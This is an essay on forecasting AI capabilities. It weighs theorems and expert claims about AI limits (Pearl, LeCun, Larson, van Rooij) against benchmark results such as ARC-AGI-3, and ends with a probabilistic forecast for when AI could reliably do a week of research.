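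Guerzhoy's objection to the proof seems decisive. The result applies in practice only if human behaviour is about as hard to learn as the hardest source a computer could sample, and van Rooij and colleagues don't prove that it is. Guerzhoy doesn't show, or claim to show, that anyone can learn human behaviour from data.

Arguments about mathematics can have the same gap. *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) starts from results by Gödel, Church and Turing, which imply that no program can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it follows from a reasonably strong set of axioms. But a program doesn't need to settle every statement to be useful. Astra settled five of Bloom's 68 conjectures. Similarly, engineers use Bayesian networks even though exact inference in them is NP-hard.

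Theorems about limits hold in practice when they cover the exact task. The Computational Complexity blog post *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) argues that AI and other advances have brought most of the benefits people would expect from a fast method for NP problems, while cryptographic codes remain unbreakable. That difference fits Guerzhoy's objection, because cipher designers try to remove every regularity a learner could use. Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that a properly used one-time pad reveals nothing about the message except its length. A forecaster can therefore put the chance that AI will ever read such messages without the key at practically zero.

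The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) includes Rice's theorem, which needs more careful interpretation. The theorem implies that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will ever print a given word. This rules out a perfect checker for all software, but it doesn't prevent anyone from checking a particular program.

### Arguments about a kind of system

Pearl himself made one of the best-known claims about what learning systems can't do. In *The Book of Why* (2018), he and the science writer Dana Mackenzie describe a ladder of causation. On the first rung, a reasoner notices which things go together. On the second, it can predict the effect of an intervention, and on the third, it can work out what would have happened if something had been different. Pearl held that machine learning was still on the first rung, and he had a proof that data from one rung is not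 enough to answer questions about a higher one.

The hospital records of fever and chills illustrate the proof. An arrow from fever to chills fits them exactly as well as an arrow from chills to fever. But the two arrows lead to different predictions about whether a drug that lowers the fever will also reduce the chills, and more records of the same type won't show which prediction is right.

Five years later, Pearl changed his mind about what this implied. Mackenzie (2023) reports in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* that he asked ChatGPT about an example from their book, in which a captain signals to two riflemen, both fire, and the prisoner dies. The question was whether the prisoner would have lived if the first rifleman had held his fire. After some prompting, ChatGPT correctly answered that the second rifleman's shot would have killed him anyway.

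The proof still holds for tables of observations. Pearl overlooked that language models learn from text, in which people have already written a great deal about causes and what might have happened. As with Ingenia, the mathematics was sound but a premise about the data was wrong.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar assumption in January 2022. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman that when you push a table, an object on it obviously moves too. He believed that no text explains this, so no language model, however large, would ever learn it from text. By 2023 language models were correctly answering questions about situations like this.

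LeCun also has a mathematical argument. A language model writes one word (strictly, one fragment of a word) at a time. If each word has a probability e of taking the answer off course for good, an answer of n words is correct with this probability:

(1 − e)^n

If e is one in a thousand, a 1,000-word answer is correct 37% of the time, and a 10,000-word answer is correct less than once in 20,000 attempts. The formula assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model can't go back and fix them. Recent models often do fix them, and Astra's five final Lean proofs contained no invalid steps.

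LeCun argues more broadly that human-level AI needs a model of the physical world, learned largely from sensory data, and that language models are the wrong route to it. This view is harder to test because the systems keep changing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to work on both pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, and reinforcement learning, in which it tries things and gets rewarded for success. If Astra does something that LeCun thought language models couldn't do, he can reply that it is no longer just a language model. He may be right, as Rutherford was about bombarding atoms, but then his argument is a poor guide to what AI companies will build next.

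Pearl still saw firm limits to AI in 2023. He told Mackenzie that ChatGPT had no causal model of its own and would need prompting from scratch to answer a question about inoculation, even one with the same structure as the firing squad example. He put reinforcement learning at "level one and three-fourths" of the ladder. He said a machine that had learned chess this way could compare two moves it had tried, but could infer nothing about a third, or about the effect of doing two things together.

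A commenter on *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind*, a LessWrong discussion, noticed that Pearl doesn't say in the interview whether he had tried GPT-3 or GPT-4. When a claim is based on trying a system out, it matters which version was tried. Wu and Yu (2025) make a more limited case for Pearl's approach, arguing that formal causal models keep their theoretical value and that giving machines a separate engine for causal inference is still reasonable. Both claims could be true even if language models learn to reason well about causes without such an engine.

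Erik Larson's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) makes a related argument about abduction, the philosophers' term for inferring explanations. Older AI programs relied on deduction, and machine learning relies on induction, or generalizing from examples. Larson argues that common sense and science depend on guessing what would explain a surprising fact, as when somebody guesses that the man in the jeweller's window might have come from a masquerade party. He holds that neither deduction nor induction can produce such guesses, and that nobody has a theory of how to program them.

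### What a low score on a test is worth

Pearl's and Larson's remaining claims concern how machines handle unfamiliar situations. The ARC Prize Foundation tests this with ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, guess the goal, and plan how to reach it. People can solve all the games, but the best AI system scored 0.5% when the foundation released the test in March 2026.

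By September, Astra had reached 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It got that score with the standard harness, the software that connects every company's model to the games in the same way. With this harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes from one move to the next. With a second harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compresses long histories, Astra scored 99.9%.

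OpenAI had already objected to the set-up in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. When OpenAI let its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol retain its reasoning and compress its history, the model finished all six levels. Much of what looked like an inability to learn was closer to an inability to remember, and changing the settings fixed it. ARC Prize has a fair reason for keeping the standard harness, since it allows direct comparisons and the foundation thinks a future AGI should cope with it. But a failure on that harness supports only a claim about a model working under those conditions.

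Astra's notes are also relevant to Pearl's limits. Astra recorded the rules of each game in a shorthand it invented, then planned sequences of changes to several mechanisms before making them. In another setup, where it could write and run code, it built a program to find its way through a maze, added rules for guards and moving patrols, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened. This seems inconsistent with the view that a machine can't predict the effect of combining actions. It also looks a lot like guessing an explanation and testing it.

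ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and counted their moves. With the second harness, Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had designed the test itself but was still too pessimistic about how AI would do. It admits that it had expected the opposite result before the release, when it thought that even an AI that solved the games might need far more exploration than people do.

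Larson could still reply that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, so there are relatively few explanations to consider. A historian has to think of explanations that no game designer has supplied. ARC Prize makes a similar point about how its games differ from the real world.

Scores on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its hardest mathematics problems, rose almost as fast. The best score was about 5% when Tier 4 launched in July 2025, and OpenAI reports 98% for Astra. But Astra settled only two of Bloom's 68 conjectures with one attempt at each. Someone who said in 2025 that AI couldn't do research-level mathematics could give up the Tier 4 version of that claim and still defend a stronger one.

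These two tests don't show that every low score will soon rise. They are well known partly because scores on them rose so fast, which is the selection effect again. Reliability on long tasks has improved more slowly. METR's figure for task length at 80% reliability was still only 3 hours and 6 minutes in May 2026, for Anthropic's Mythos preview. The figure has been rising for years, but a research project usually takes weeks or months, and no system has come near that length at 80% reliability.

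### When it is fair to move the test

Skeptics often respond to a good score by saying that the test didn't measure the ability. They can be right, because a program might have seen the answers in training or found a shortcut that the designers missed. The ban on calculators in Steinhardt's MATH forecasts ruled out one shortcut.

Van Rooij and colleagues go further and call existing systems "decoys" that seem human-like until somebody tests them rigorously. They advise anyone who finds an AI very human-like to test it more critically. This is good advice for a psychologist choosing a model of the mind, but if the researchers used it to defend their theorem, they could dismiss any result by calling the test too easy.

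A critic has a much stronger case for a new test if she said before the result what the old test would miss. When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, it warned that a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI. When Astra scored nearly perfectly, the foundation called the result a major advance and repeated the warning. It also conceded that Astra had met the test's standard by efficiently working out the causes in an unfamiliar game and reaching a goal without instructions. It is now looking for ways to test open-ended innovation.

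The new test should also be one that capable people can pass, and the critic should say what result would change her mind. If she sets a harder test only after AI passes the last one, and never says which test would be final, nobody can check her prediction.

Enthusiasts also change the test. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, even though Sol was tested with the standard harness and Astra with a different one. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still an enormous improvement over Sol. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made the same mistake.

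### When nobody knows how

Pólya based his claim only on being unable to see how a machine could acquire a background. He had no theorem, and nobody had tested a machine on plausible reasoning and seen it fail. Von Neumann assumed in his retort that somebody had to describe a task precisely before a machine could do it. When that was true, the lack of a description was decent evidence that the machine was some way off. It is weaker evidence today because systems learn so much from examples, and Astra, for instance, invented shorthand without needing to be given a method.

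In his interview with Mackenzie, Pearl made a more careful denial than Pólya's. He thinks scientists often make a small change to a theory and test the new version. On whether a machine could do that, he said "Not today," but added, "I can envision how it can be done." He suggested that a machine that chooses its own experiments should also be able to modify its theory and carry on. He limited the denial to 2023 and described a method, so later readers can check whether anybody has used it.

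A forecaster who knows only that no method has been found yet has to guess how often such methods turn up, based on how many people are looking and how well they have done on similar problems. That guess can support "probably not this year" but not "never", and even "probably not this year" is less certain when thousands of well-funded people are working on the problem.

### A forecast about a week of research

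Take the claim that AI can't reliably do a week of research by itself. To make this testable, suppose somebody collects 100 unpublished research tasks in computing, each of which took a skilled researcher about 40 hours. One AI system gets one attempt at each, with any harness and no human help. Experts judge the results by criteria written in advance, without knowing whether a person or a machine did the work. The claim fails once a system succeeds on at least 80 tasks. (A system that could really do 75% of such tasks would pass by luck about 15% of the time, so a narrow pass would need repeating.)

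The obstacle is the accumulation of errors, as in LeCun's formula. METR's figure implies 80% success over 3.1 hours. If fatal mistakes happen at a constant rate, a 40-hour task is about 13 such stretches in a row:

0.80^(40 / 3.1) ≈ 0.06

So a system at the May 2026 level would succeed about 6% of the time. To reach 80%, it would have to make fatal mistakes about one thirteenth as often. Developers can work toward this by training models that make fewer mistakes, having systems check and repair their own work, dividing a project among several agents, or improving the memory a system keeps. On ARC-AGI-3, a change in memory alone made a large difference.

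Going from 3.1 hours to 40 takes 3.7 doublings. METR's doubling time since 2023 is 131 days, though METR measured it at 50% reliability. The expert panel's forecast for 2026 implied a doubling time of about seven months. Research is also messier than METR's software tasks. If systems can therefore handle research tasks only a quarter as long, that adds two more doublings.

| Doubling time | 40 hours on METR-style tasks | 40 hours if research is four times harder |
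|---|---|---|
| 131 days | September 2027 | May 2028 |
| 7 months | July 2028 | September 2029 |

These dates assume that more work of the present kind is enough. If the two rates are equally likely and research is four times harder, the chance of success by the end of 2028 is about 50%. By the end of 2031 it is perhaps 95%, allowing for the possibility that research is more than four times harder.

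Reliability over a whole week might instead depend on an idea that nobody has had. The trend would then flatten until somebody found it. Many well-funded researchers are looking, so a 10% chance of finding it each year seems a reasonable guess. Counting from the end of 2026, that gives a 19% chance by the end of 2028 and 41% by the end of 2031.

| What stands in the way | By the end of 2028 | By the end of 2031 |
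|---|---|---|
| Only more work of the present kind | 50% | 95% |
| A missing idea | 19% | 41% |
| A theorem that covers the task | 0% | 0% |
| Forecast: 65% more work, 35% a missing idea | 39% | 76% |

The 65% is a judgment based on how long METR's trend has lasted, and the 35% reflects how little anyone has measured on tasks this long. The probability that AI can do this is therefore about 40% by the end of 2028 and 75% by the end of 2031. Someone who says today that AI can't do this is right, but shouldn't be confident that the claim will still be true in five years.

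The chance that somebody finds a missing idea grows every year, whereas a theorem that covers the task keeps the probability of success at zero permanently if its premises hold. How far a theorem should lower the forecast therefore depends on how likely its premises are to hold. Someone who gives the disputed premise in van Rooij and colleagues' proof a 5% chance of being true should lower the 2031 figure only from 76% to 72%, while someone who gives it a 95% chance should lower the figure to 4%.

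New evidence could change the forecast well before 2031. By the end of 2027, METR's measure at 80% reliability should reach about 75 hours at the faster rate and 22 hours at the slower one, though METR would need many more long tasks to measure this. A reading below 8 hours would suggest that the trend had stalled. If such a reading has an 80% chance of occurring when an idea is missing and a 5% chance otherwise, it provides 12 decibans of evidence and raises the probability of a missing idea from 35% to about 90%. The chance of success by the end of 2031 would then fall to about 40%.

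A high reading would be weaker evidence if systems still failed on the research tasks themselves. Suppose a system could reliably do 40-hour software tasks but succeeded on only ten of the 100 research tasks. That would suggest research is far more than four times harder, and the forecaster should move her dates later even though the trend had continued.
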